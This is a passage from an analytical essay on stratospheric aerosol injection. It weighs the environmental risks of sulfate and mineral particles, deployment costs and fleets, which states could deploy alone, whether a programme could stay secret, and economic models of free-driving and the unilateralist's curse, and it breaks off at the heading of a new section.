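Some researchers want to replace sulfate with solid particles that absorb less heat. Vattioni and colleagues compared sulfur dioxide with calcite, the main mineral in limestone, and alumina, an oxide of aluminium. For the same radiative forcing, the solids heated the stratosphere up to 70 per cent less than sulfur dioxide did. They raised water vapour by about 3 per cent or less, compared with 18 per cent for sulfur dioxide. However, the solids required more material by mass, which the researchers think would make deployment about 50 per cent more expensive.

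Their best estimate was a very small effect on ozone. But at a forcing of −1 watt per square metre, the change in global ozone could be anywhere from a 14 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise, depending on how acids in the stratosphere react with the minerals. The authors consider both extremes unlikely. A 14 per cent loss would be about double the worst loss that chlorine pollution caused in the 1990s.

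Even severe damage to the ozone layer would probably fall well short of a global catastrophe. Skin cancer kills roughly 120,000 people a year. If the damage multiplied that by ten for 50 years, about 60 million people would die, less than a tenth of the 800 million deaths at the low end of Tang and Kemp's range. The harm to crops and ocean plankton is harder to estimate.

Lostier, Segev and colleagues (2026), in *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection*, began to narrow the range by exposing four minerals to hydrogen chloride, one of the compounds that hold chlorine in a harmless form. At stratospheric concentrations, the share of the surface that the gas covered varied between minerals by a factor of about 10,000. Calcite took up the most and amorphous silica, a glass-like form of sand's main ingredient, the least. The researchers infer that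 amorphous silica would destroy much less ozone than calcite or alumina. But they measured uptake at room temperature, about 75°C warmer than the stratosphere, and several of them work for Stardust, which is developing silica particles.

Getting enough of any mineral into the air as separate particles is also difficult. In *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, Hack, McNeill and colleagues (2025) examined materials, supply chains and methods of release. The world has too little diamond, which would otherwise suit the task well. Demand from SAI would strain supplies of cubic zirconia and of rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, and make them much more expensive. Alumina and calcium carbonate are plentiful, but like the other candidates they clump when ground finely enough. Clumps scatter less sunlight, and those several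 thousandths of a millimetre across can trap more heat than they reflect. The team concluded that there may be fewer low-risk ways to carry out SAI than the modelling literature suggests, especially with solids. McNeill told State of the Planet, in *How Hard Is It to Dim the Sun?* (2025), that deployment could turn out in far more ways than anyone had appreciated.

Stardust has since made progress on clumping. In *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection* (Segev, Levine and colleagues, 2026), its researchers coated silica spheres to repel water and blew them through nozzles with compressed air. Between 50 and 85 per cent of the coated powder, by mass, came out as particles under a thousandth of a millimetre across, compared with 10 per cent of the uncoated powder. They ran the test in a tunnel at ground level and measured no more than four metres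 from the nozzle, so they could not tell whether particles would clump later in a plume. The tunnel could handle only tens of kilograms an hour, while a programme releasing a million tonnes a year would average more than 100 tonnes an hour. Clumping now looks like an engineering problem that someone may solve, but the chemistry of solids in the real stratosphere remains almost untested.

### Do volcanoes rule out a surprise?

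Volcanoes have put sulfate into the stratosphere throughout human history. If sulfate could set off some runaway process, one of the large eruptions should have done it. Tang and Kemp credit John Halstead with a version of this argument.

Past eruptions are good evidence against any disaster that a sulfate layer would trigger quickly. Even after Tambora, the climate recovered within a few years. Ice cores record a few dozen eruptions at least as large as Pinatubo in the past 2,500 years. If there were 40, and each had the same chance *p* of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them safely would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 7 per cent. So even if none of them caused a catastrophe, which patchy records of ancient populations cannot quite confirm, the count alone excludes only risks above about 7 per cent per eruption, and the case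 for a much lower figure has to rest on physics.

An eruption is also a single pulse that ends before the deep ocean, ice sheets or forests have time to respond. Clusters of eruptions resemble SAI more closely. Tree rings show unusually cold summers in parts of the Northern Hemisphere for decades after the eruptions of 536, 540 and 547. But those eruptions cooled a world that had not warmed, whereas SAI would hold back warming while carbon dioxide stayed high.

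Sulfate aerosol can also gain a serious side effect when people change the atmosphere in other ways. When Tambora erupted, the stratosphere contained very little chlorine, so the sulfate could destroy little ozone. By the time Pinatubo erupted, industry had added a great deal of chlorine, and Antarctic ozone fell by a further 40 to 60 DU after the eruption. Tang and Kemp make a similar point about ecosystems, which climate change and other human pressures are already pushing into unfamiliar states.

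The volcanic record provides almost no evidence about solid particles, since no eruption has kept the stratosphere filled with calcite or coated silica for years. Anyone whose confidence rests on that record should therefore prefer sulfate, despite its known side effects.

### Starting small and stopping if harm appears

Supporters of SAI can also reply that operators could begin with a small dose, raise it over a decade or more, and stop if harm appeared, since the particles soon fall out of the stratosphere.

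This reply works best for effects that instruments can measure directly. Satellites and balloons already track ozone and stratospheric temperature, so a large error in the chemistry would probably show up early. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements that SRM systems should meet*, argue that any system should measure its radiative forcing and be able to adjust it month by month. They work for Stardust, which has an interest in showing that SAI is controllable, yet they accept that no laboratory or small field test can reveal its effects on climate, and that natural variation can hide those effects in a given region for years or decades. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) had already made the same point about brief or low-level tests.

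Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, tested how soon climate data would show which SAI strategy was in use. They trained a statistical classifier on yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice from simulations of five strategies, all starting in 2035 and aiming to bring warming down to 1.0°C. The classifier could reliably tell the strategies apart only after 8 to 14 years. Earlier work with the same climate model found that it took about five years to distinguish a world with SAI from one without it.

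The study did not test how long it would take to detect harm, and it used one climate model with three runs per strategy. The classifier recognised one strategy more easily at doses that produced more cooling, but could not recognise it reliably at a lower dose, with a target of 1.5°C. Starting with a small dose would therefore limit the damage if something went wrong, but would also produce less evidence of the problem.

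People might also think SAI was doing harm when it was not. *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment* (Keys, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) examined ten simulations in which SAI held global warming at 1.5°C. The runs differed only in their natural variability. In one, 49 per cent of the land surface still warmed over the first decade. Depending on the run, 10 to 55 per cent of the world's people lived in places that warmed. Beijing stopped warming in one run and began warming in another. A government that had promised cooling might abandon a programme that was working, or increase the dose when it should not.

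A rough calculation shows which harms operators could detect during a gradual start. If a region's yearly rainfall typically varies from its average by σ, and SAI shifts that average by δ, it takes about (2σ/δ)² years to distinguish the shift from chance. In India, where σ is about 10 per cent, that would be about 100 years for a 2 per cent drop, 16 years for a 5 per cent drop, and a year or two for a 20 per cent drop. Operators would therefore notice the kind of crop failure that could cause a global famine long before they could prove a modest regional loss.

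A gradual start would protect less against effects that appear only above some threshold, because a small dose would give no sign of them. Harm that builds up slowly and is hard to reverse could also go unnoticed. The ozone hole had both features to some degree. Industry released the gases that caused it for decades before anyone saw the hole. Governments agreed to restrict the gases within two years of the discovery, but the ozone layer will take until the second half of this century to recover.

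Stopping SAI would also require someone willing and able to do it. Tang and Kemp argue that a gradual start and an orderly retreat both assume almost ideal governance. A state in a hurry might increase the dose quickly, and an established programme would have aircraft, contracts and supporters that made it hard to end. Once SAI masked a lot of warming, ending it quickly would be dangerous. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* continues the search for unexpected effects after cooling has begun, by which time these pressures would already exist.

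### What probability the argument supports

Tang and Kemp conclude that no known mechanism would cause an environmental catastrophe, but that nobody can rule one out. This supports a probability above zero but no particular estimate. The same could be said of any large change to the climate, including warming itself, which carries its own risk of tipping points.

To cause a global catastrophe, an unforeseen side effect of SAI would have to be one that neither models nor volcanic eruptions have revealed. It would also have to be severe enough to kill hundreds of millions of people, most plausibly by cutting world harvests by tens of per cent. Finally, it would have to escape notice at low doses, prove irreversible, or occur while operators refused to stop.

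Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these three things are 10 per cent, 1 per cent and 30 per cent, each given the ones before. The combined probability is 0.03 per cent, or about 1 in 3,300. If each guess could be up to three times too high or too low, the combined probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 120. For a disaster that killed 800 million people, expected deaths would range from about 9,000 to 6.5 million. Existing evidence cannot show where in that range the true figure lies, or whether it lies there at all.

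The evidence gives some indication of what would raise the risk of unforeseen side effects. The volcanic record and early monitoring would both offer some protection if a sulfate programme were modest and grew slowly. Neither safeguard would be available if a single state quickly built up a thick layer of an untested mineral.

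## Who is able to deploy it alone?

A state that wanted to build up a thick sulfate layer by itself would have to pay for the flights, obtain suitable aircraft, and withstand opposition. Early discussion focused on cost. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* (2008) that cooling the planet would cost so little, compared with cutting emissions, that one country could do it. According to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, researchers have speculated that a small island state such as Tuvalu might go ahead, or a billionaire, whom they call "Greenfinger" after the James Bond villain Goldfinger.

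### What 1°C of cooling would cost

In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported "high agreement" that modified aircraft could inject millions of tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year at about 20 kilometres, the height needed in the tropics. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, found that this agreement rested largely on one study, which had proposed modifying business jets. The other two studies the panel cited drew on it. The manufacturers confirmed to Smith and Wagner that the jets cannot fly above about 16 kilometres. Airliners and military transports cannot reach 20 kilometres either, and fighters cannot stay there.

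Smith and Wagner therefore sketched a new aircraft. It would weigh about as much as a large single-aisle airliner but have twice the wing area, four engines instead of two, and a short body holding 25 tonnes of molten sulfur. The crew would burn the sulfur on board. Each sulfur atom would join with two oxygen atoms from the air, doubling the weight, so each flight would release 50 tonnes of sulfur dioxide. A flight would last about five hours, with only one at the right altitude.

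The estimated average cost is about $1,400 per tonne of sulfur dioxide in 2018 dollars. That covers fuel, crews, maintenance, and developing and buying the aircraft. The sulfur itself makes up about 3 per cent of the total.

Cooling the planet by 1°C would take roughly 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, the middle of the range from climate models. This contains 6 million tonnes of sulfur, which would take 240,000 flights a year, or about 660 a day, at 25 tonnes of sulfur a flight. One aircraft could make about 55 flights a month, so the fleet would need about 360 aircraft plus spares. At $1,400 per tonne of sulfur dioxide, the programme would cost about $17 billion a year.

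| Sulfur dioxide needed for 1°C | Flights a year | Aircraft, without spares | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million tonnes | 160,000 | about 240 | $11 billion |
| 12 million tonnes | 240,000 | about 360 | $17 billion |
| 16 million tonnes | 320,000 | about 480 | $22 billion |

Wake Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) estimates a cost of about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. Smith is an author of most of the research on who could deploy SAI, so other people's estimates are a useful check. The earlier study that proposed the business jets also priced a new aircraft, at about $1,500 per tonne. A student team at Delft University of Technology designed one that would cost about $4,000 per tonne, or $48 billion a year for 12 million tonnes.

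The cheaper estimates rely on burning elemental sulfur aboard the aircraft. Nobody has yet developed the technology to do this, according to a 2026 study of six sulfur compounds by James Franke, Smith and others (summarised in Solar Geoengineering Updates, June 2026). Carrying sulfur dioxide instead would double the number of flights and the size of the fleet, and nearly double the cost. Hydrogen sulfide would avoid most of this increase because it weighs about half as much as the sulfur dioxide it turns into, but it is flammable and the cost of producing it is uncertain.

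A fair range for the direct cost of 1°C of cooling is therefore about $10 billion to $50 billion a year. Monitoring the effects would add perhaps $3 billion a year, judging by the whole US climate research budget. The top of the range is less than 0.2 per cent of US economic output. ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit*, an article from a corporate governance institute, puts the cost at $10 billion to $20 billion and compares it with the trillions at stake in climate damage and decarbonisation. Barrett's claim holds for large economies, but Tuvalu would have to spend hundreds of times its national output every year.

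### The aircraft and the airbases

Smith and Wagner thought dozens of countries had the money and expertise for a programme that would reach 0.3°C of cooling after 15 years. About 50 had military budgets above $3 billion, more than the programme's average yearly cost of $2.25 billion. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) found that far fewer countries could deploy without substantial help and against substantial opposition. Its number was lower because it considered a bigger and faster programme, and looked at industry and power as well as money.

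In their scenario, SAI in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres makes the world 1°C cooler by mid-century than it would otherwise be. The planet would cool by about 0.5°C per decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming. They do not think this would be sensible, but chose it because some influential commentators have proposed something close to it.

Reaching 1°C of cooling by 2050 would also be hard. Smith and Wagner allowed seven years to develop the aircraft, then increased the annual amount of sulfur dioxide by 0.2 million tonnes each year. On that schedule, a programme begun in 2027 would reach 0.3°C of cooling in about 2048. To reach 1°C by 2050, it would have to expand three to four times as fast. A crash military programme could cut several years from development, at a higher price. SRM360 expects the aircraft and bases for 1°C of cooling to take at least two decades.

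The fleet would need between just under a hundred and several hundred aircraft, none of which exists today. Horton and colleagues argue that only established aerospace companies could design and build them. These companies depend on their home governments for contracts and finance, so they would not start without at least tacit official support. Smith's 2020 paper put a programme "well beyond" the means of any individual, but someone worth $500 billion could pay $18 billion a year for more than 25 years. That person's main obstacle would be getting a company such as Boeing or Airbus, and therefore a government, to agree. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

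Horton and colleagues identify ten states with the necessary industry: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Ten looks generous if the test is who could act without substantial help. By their own lists of leading manufacturers, Canada, India and Brazil have no engine maker, and the United Kingdom and Japan have no airframe maker. Germany makes engines but shares its airframe maker, Airbus, with France. Only the United States, France, Russia and China have both kinds of manufacturer to themselves. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that no country is fully self-sufficient, but a state that had to import its engines could lose its supply as soon as the supplier's government objected.

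The aircraft would also need bases at low latitudes on both sides of the equator. Six of the ten states have access to them now. The United States and Brazil have territory there, the United States, France, Britain and Russia control airbases there, and China is building and financing infrastructure. Russia's access depends on its airbase in Syria and on the Wagner Group, a Russian military company, remaining in Africa. India may be close enough to the equator to manage. Germany, Japan and Canada have no suitable bases but are rich and influential enough that they might obtain them.

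### Proceeding against opposition

Being able to build and fly the aircraft would not be enough if other states were determined to stop the programme. Horton and colleagues argue that the world is bipolar, with two states far more powerful than the rest, and that only those two could go ahead regardless. In 2023, adjusted for price differences, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion, the United States' about $27 trillion, and India's, the third largest, about $13 trillion.

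They use India to show how the United States and China could stop a lesser power. India's drug industry relies on Chinese ingredients, and its armed forces rely on Russian equipment and spare parts that China could pressure Russia to withhold. Both superpowers could also attack India's digital infrastructure. If both supported a deployment, nobody could stop it, and if both opposed it, it probably would not happen. The authors think it is impossible to say in advance which would prevail if the two disagreed.

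Three Cold War cases illustrate this. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted scientific research in Antarctica, and it went ahead under the 1959 treaty. Both wanted to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the tests eventually stopped. They disagreed over Project West Ford, an American plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the experiment, but the United States launched it anyway in 1963, and the Soviet Union responded with a letter to the United Nations. Satellites soon made the technology obsolete, which did more than diplomacy to end the dispute.

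The nuclear case is weaker support than it first appears. The two superpowers and Britain agreed to stop atmospheric testing in 1963, but France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. Both were then lesser powers defying the superpowers, and they stopped only after years of pressure and, at least in France's case, secret American help with underground testing. A nuclear-armed state that ran an SAI programme against superpower opposition for 11 or 17 years could mask a good deal of warming before it gave in.

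However, stopping an SAI programme would be easier than stopping bomb tests. A country can test a bomb on its own remote territory a few times a year, but cooling the planet by 1°C would take hundreds of flights every day from known bases, several of them abroad, and a steady supply of engines and spare parts. Opponents would have many places to apply pressure and decades to do it.

The assumption of a bipolar world is also open to doubt. It fits economic output better than military spending. The United States spent $916 billion on defence in 2023, China $269 billion and Russia $109 billion, so the gap between first and second was wider than the gap between second and third. India's economy could also catch up with America's. If it kept growing four percentage points a year faster, it would be as large by about 2042, well before the scenario's end date. Horton and colleagues recognise this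 possibility but assume that bipolarity will last until at least mid-century because nobody can predict when it will end.

Their definition of acting alone also leaves out small coalitions. France, Germany and Britain together have Airbus, Rolls-Royce, several other engine makers and suitable airbases. None of the three could defy both superpowers by itself, but together they would be much harder to coerce than India. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* suggests that a powerful country that wanted SRM would be more likely to gather partners than to act alone.

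Finally, Horton and colleagues treat each superpower as a single actor with a settled view, although they say that neither government has an official position. American politics is already divided on the question. Peterson and Nicholson (2025) point out in *SRM Governance Horizons* that some US states are passing laws that would block SRM, partly because of the conspiracy theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. If neither superpower cared much about SRM, the other eight countries would have far more freedom to deploy it. Horton and colleagues mention this case but do not analyse it.

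### Smaller programmes

The conclusion that only two countries could deploy it alone applies to a large, rapid programme. More states could manage a smaller one, especially near the poles, where the stratosphere is low enough for existing aircraft to reach.

SRM360 describes an Arctic programme in which modified airliners, such as the Boeing 777, would release about 2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year and cool the globe by about 0.1°C. Preparations would take at least a decade, and the programme would cost billions of dollars a year. Each tonne would cool the planet only about 60 per cent as much as a tonne released at high altitude across both hemispheres, because particles fall out of the lower polar stratosphere sooner. A large programme confined to the Arctic would also push the tropical rain belt southwards, with the risks for the Sahel that Haywood and colleagues found in simulations.

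A programme could avoid the imbalance by treating both poles. In Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Smith explains that one fleet could serve both, because each pole needs shading only during its six sunlit months, which alternate. Smith thought that only the largest economies could pay for the aircraft and bases. But a state without an aerospace industry can buy airliners, including second-hand ones, so polar injection relaxes the constraint that limited the list to ten.

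Horton and colleagues describe another possibility, a "subscale" deployment. It would be large enough to measurably change the stratospheric aerosol layer and the Earth's energy balance, but small enough for the deploying state to argue that it was causing no significant harm across borders, the threshold in international law. All ten states could begin one. The superpowers might object less strongly, and Horton (2026) argues in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics* that the first state to act might also gain prestige.

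The danger of a subscale programme is that it could grow. Stopping a programme that masked 0.1°C of warming would bring back only that 0.1°C, which is far from a catastrophe. But the programme would give its operator trained crews, working aircraft and a precedent. Horton and colleagues expect a small start to change other governments' positions, but cannot say whether it would make a large programme easier or harder.

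### Private companies

SRM360 estimates that anyone with about $30 million could buy a business jet and release a few tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere at high latitudes. This would have no measurable effect on the climate and would be useful mainly as a publicity stunt.

Make Sunsets started launching its balloons in Mexico and moved to the United States after Mexico announced a ban on SRM. Poulin reports that it launched balloons in Nevada and California over the next two years. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities, but the company said it had launched more balloons as recently as February 2026. Make Sunsets had reported releasing 0.1 tons, and one flight of Smith and Wagner's aircraft would release about 500 times as much.

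Large-scale deployment by balloon would be expensive. A balloon company quoted Smith and Wagner about $40,000 per tonne, nearly 30 times the cost by aircraft. At that price, 12 million tonnes a year would cost $480 billion. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Jesse Reynolds and Gernot Wagner imagine activists or campaign groups launching many small balloons, perhaps with a government's quiet approval, and conclude that this would be feasible and hard for other states to control. But at the quoted price, even 0.01°C of cooling would cost nearly $5 billion a year, so the method seems more likely to cause a diplomatic dispute than to build up a thick aerosol layer.

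Stardust, with its silica particles, is a more serious enterprise. Peterson and Nicholson reported in December 2025 that it aimed to have a system ready for deployment by 2030. Its $60 million is a large sum for this field, and DW, the German broadcaster, quotes Cynthia Scharf of the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, as worrying that such money is "not accountable to anyone". But Smith and Wagner estimated that a programme would have to spend $3.6 billion, 60 times as much, before its first flight. The shortest development time that aircraft builders suggested to them was five years. Stardust could therefore have particles and dispersal equipment ready by 2030 but no aircraft able to carry them to 20 kilometres in the tropics.

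A government would probably have to supply the fleet. Stardust's work could still make it easier for a single state to act, because a state that bought a finished system could skip much of the research and would need only the aircraft. Once it had a system to sell, the company would also have a financial reason to find such a state.

### Could it be done in secret?

Smith and Wagner thought it close to impossible for a state to run a programme secretly and so avoid having to overcome opposition. Even in its first year, the programme they described would use eight large aircraft of an unfamiliar design and make about 4,000 flights. Its bases would be at 15 and 30 degrees north and south, and no country spans those latitudes, so several governments would have to know about it. A state could instead operate from one island on the equator, but it would then have to inject more sulfur for the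 same cooling or fly up to 2,000 miles each way to reach the better latitudes. The longer flights would roughly double the fleet and the cost.

Building the aircraft in secret would be more feasible. The US Air Force flew its F-117 stealth aircraft for years before acknowledging them in 1988. A state could present a high-altitude tanker as a military project, and other governments might then have only a year or two of warning instead of seven.

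Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, found that civilians in countries with no part in a programme could reliably detect it by either of two methods, well before it was large enough to affect the climate of other countries. The first method uses satellite instruments that already monitor sulfur dioxide from sources such as power stations, and which could detect the plumes soon after the aircraft released them. The second is to spot the aircraft. A state could hide small experiments, but these would have negligible effects at the surface.

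Either signal would come much sooner than a detectable change in the climate, which would take years. The finding applies most clearly to sulfur, though, because instruments that look for sulfur dioxide would not register silica or calcite. To detect a programme using those materials, outsiders would have to see the aircraft or notice the thicker particle layer with other instruments.

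## Would a state choose to act alone, and how far would it cool the planet?

A state that could deploy SAI alone would have to weigh the benefits of cooling against how other states might respond. The standard economic model leaves out those responses, so it shows how much a state might cool the planet if no other state opposed it.

### The country that wants the most cooling

Emission cuts have a free-rider problem. Each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so most countries cut too little. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Weitzman (2015) argued that SRM has nearly the opposite problem, which he called the free-driver problem. SRM is so cheap that one country can pay for all the cooling it wants, and every other country then gets that cooling too, whether it wants it or not.

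In his model, cooling costs nothing and nobody can reverse it. Each country has an ideal amount of cooling, *x*, and suffers a loss if the actual amount, *y*, is different:

- if there is too much cooling, the loss is λ(*y* − *x*)
- if there is too little, the loss is (1 − λ)(*x* − *y*)

Weitzman sets λ at 3/4, which makes a degree too much cooling three times as harmful as a degree too little. He admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

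Suppose five countries with equal populations, A to E, want 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2°C of cooling respectively. At 1°C, D and E still want more, so they add to it. At 1.5°C, only E wants more, and it keeps adding until cooling reaches 2°C. The other four cannot remove any cooling, so the total stays at 2°C.

| Country | Cooling it wants | Loss with no SRM | Loss at 0.5°C | Loss at 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
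| A | 0°C | 0 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5°C | 0.125 | 0 | 1.125 |
| C | 1°C | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| D | 1.5°C | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| E | 2°C | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.25 | 1.125 | 3.75 |

The total loss is smallest at 0.5°C. At E's preferred level, it is more than three times that minimum and three times the loss without SRM.

That last comparison depends heavily on λ. If too much and too little cooling were equally harmful, E's 2°C would be as bad for the group as no SRM. If a degree too little were three times as harmful as a degree too much, the totals would swap, and the group would be far better off with E's 2°C than with no SRM. Weitzman accepts that the weights could be reversed in some scenarios. A very hot world, close to dangerous tipping points, might be one.

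Weitzman's remedy is a world assembly in which any increase in cooling needs three-quarters of the votes, weighted by population, and any decrease needs only one-quarter. In the example, four of the five countries would vote to go from zero to 0.5°C, but only three would vote to go to 1°C, so the cooling would stop at 0.5°C, the best level for the group. He concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive.

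The other countries could also pay E to hold back. If E reduced the cooling from 2°C to 0.5°C, it would lose 0.375 and the other four would gain a combined 3.0, enough to compensate E eight times over. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024), a review of the economic research, describes a 2023 model by Bakalova and Belaia in which the countries that wanted less cooling could likewise afford to buy off those that wanted more. But each payer would prefer that the others paid, so the free-rider problem would return.

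### Free-driving in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) turned the model into a game for 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two and were not told that the game was about climate. After ten practice rounds in groups of two teams, they played 15 rounds in groups of six teams.

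In each round a team received 150 tokens and chose how much to "produce", from 0 to 15 units, at a cost of 4 tokens a unit. It then lost 10 tokens for every unit of difference between the group's total and the team's own ideal. Two teams in each group had an ideal of 2, two had 6 and two had 10. The group as a whole would have earned the most with a total of 6.

The average total was 9.8. The two teams that wanted 10 accounted for 86 per cent of production and earned about 65 per cent more than the teams that wanted 2. The groups earned 82 per cent of the maximum possible.

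Half of the groups played a version in which teams could also produce negative units, representing counter-geoengineering, in which one state cancels the cooling caused by another. The total averaged 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but it varied widely. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds, zero or less in about 23 per cent, and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. Groups earned 34 per cent of the possible maximum, half of what theory predicted, and even the teams with the middle ideal did worse than in the simpler game.

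About a third of that loss came from teams cancelling one another's production. The rest came from totals that were far too high or too low. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams at the extremes held back to avoid an escalating contest, which left the others unable to guess what they would do. The swings shrank as the teams gained experience but never disappeared.

The experiment is good evidence that people will overcool when the rules reward it, but it cannot show that real states face such rules. A team that wanted more cooling paid 4 tokens to avoid a loss of 10. In the simpler game, the other teams could punish those that wanted a total of 10 only by pushing the total above 10, which would have cost the punisher 14 tokens per extra unit and each target only 10. The teams also could not talk to one another, and talking would probably have helped. The swings in the second version were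 possible only because teams could go from no production to full production between rounds, whereas a real fleet would take many years to build.

In two further versions of the same experiment, teams could promise to pay others for producing less. Ghidoni and colleagues reported these versions separately in 2023, and Heyen and Tavoni also review them. A simple treaty reduced the excess more than free-form promises did. However, many offers were too unattractive to change the recipients' behaviour, so the groups still missed the best outcome.

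### When the most mistaken government decides

A free driver understands its interests and pursues them, but too much SRM could also result if every government wanted what was best for the world and some misjudged it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, 20 countries can deploy SAI. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and deploys it, cooling the planet by almost 1°C.

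If SAI would be harmful, and each of *N* governments independently has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 10 per cent, that chance is 19 per cent for two governments, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for 20. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether ten states could go ahead, as the industrial requirements suggest, or only the two that could defy strong opposition.

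Governments would not judge independently, though, because they would read the same scientific assessments, which draw on the same small set of climate models. If they always made the same errors, the chance of a mistaken deployment would stay at 10 per cent however many governments there were. The true figure for ten states would lie between 10 and 65 per cent. Shared errors would make it less likely that one government was wrong alone, but more governments would share any mistake, leaving fewer to object.

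A government that finds that no other wants to act could also take this as a sign that it has been too optimistic, as Bostrom and colleagues argue any decision-maker should. In one version of their model, where the typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, a decision-maker who is the only one able to act should do so if the estimated benefit is above zero. The estimate should exceed 0.54 if two are able to act, and 1 if four are.

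Giving every state a veto would not solve the problem. If any of ten governments could block a beneficial programme, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 65 per cent of the time.

The unilateralist's curse is worst when nobody can undo the action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Their descendants overran farmland. Sulfate, by contrast, falls out of the stratosphere within a couple of years, so a mistaken programme would have to continue for a long time to do great damage. Other governments could use that time to persuade or force the operator to stop.

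### Which governments might be tempted

Keys and Bell (2024) tried to identify the states most likely to start SAI without broad international consent. They looked for states that were capable of SAI, had a strong motive to change their own climate, could be confident of keeping the programme going and getting the result they wanted, and would care little about global condemnation. The states that met all or most of these conditions clustered around the Arabian Sea, whose coastal countries include India, Pakistan, Iran and Oman.

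Of those four countries, only India is also among the ten with the aerospace industry for a large programme. Keys and Bell looked for states that might be willing to act, while Horton and colleagues looked for states that could build the aircraft and resist pressure. A government that ignores condemnation may still need foreign engines. Apart from India, the states with the strongest motive therefore seem to be mostly those that others could stop most easily.

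Hot countries tend to want more cooling, so the free driver's climate also affects how much it would choose. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) cites India, Brazil and Indonesia as countries that would prefer the planet to absorb less sunlight. India and Brazil are the only mainly hot countries among the ten, and both are vulnerable to pressure from the United States and China. If only a superpower could get its way, the free driver would be whichever of the United States and China wanted more cooling, and that country might well want less than India does.

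Most climate simulations of solar radiation management assume a well-coordinated programme, so researchers know little about how a programme run by one state would affect the weather. Diao, Keys and colleagues (2025) took a first step by using a climate model to simulate one state starting alone, followed by two possible reactions from other states. They wanted to show how the climate produced by one government's action could influence the next government's decision.

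### Is the lone state a myth?

Joshua Horton, who later led the study of the ten capable states, argued in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (2011) that the fear of unilateral deployment was misplaced. He complained that this fear had slowed research and contributed to moratoria under two environmental treaties. His central claim was that no state could succeed by itself, because an SAI programme would work as intended only if other states kept cutting emissions, ran no clashing programmes, and took no countermeasures. Horton called this a "logic of multilateralism".

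In an article for SRM360, Horton (2024) concludes that a rational leader would be unlikely to act alone. He argues that the benefits of cooling would be uncertain, take years to appear and be shared with the whole world. The harms would come at once and fall mainly on the state itself, and could include sanctions, diplomatic isolation and even military strikes.

By a rough calculation, sanctions could more than triple what India would pay to cool the planet by 1°C. The cooling itself would cost about $17 billion a year. India's economy produces roughly $4 trillion a year, so sanctions that cost it 1 per cent of output would add $40 billion a year.

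Several other researchers doubt the more dramatic scenarios. Parson (2013), in *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance*, thought the risk from small states and private actors was overstated and worried more about powerful states. Rabitz (2016), in *Going Rogue*, found some of the scenarios that alarm the public implausible, but could conceive of others in which an actor would be willing and able to act alone. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on engineered particles, considers a lone programme technically possible but politically unlikely to last the decades that SAI would require. It relies on Horton's argument, so it adds little independent support.

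John Halstead also found Horton persuasive. In *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk* (2018), he concluded that people overstate the risk of unilateral deployment, although SAI would bring other serious security risks. In a later online discussion, he offered an even bet of £500 that no single state would deploy SAI alone for more than six months in the next 30 years. The other participant replied that India might have bigger concerns than its relations with allies if millions of its people faced famine. Halstead still doubted that India would deploy SAI alone, since this would almost certainly anger China.

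The bet is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Anyone who put the chance of a lone deployment below 50 per cent would expect to profit from it, and even a 30 per cent chance would be a very serious risk.

Horton's argument applies best to weak states, because other countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. Sanctions against the United States or China would hurt the countries that imposed them, and each would be tempted to leave sanctions to the others. The argument also applies better to continuing a programme than to starting one, because a leader could win praise at home for acting as soon as the first aircraft took off, even though cooling takes years.

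### A state in an emergency

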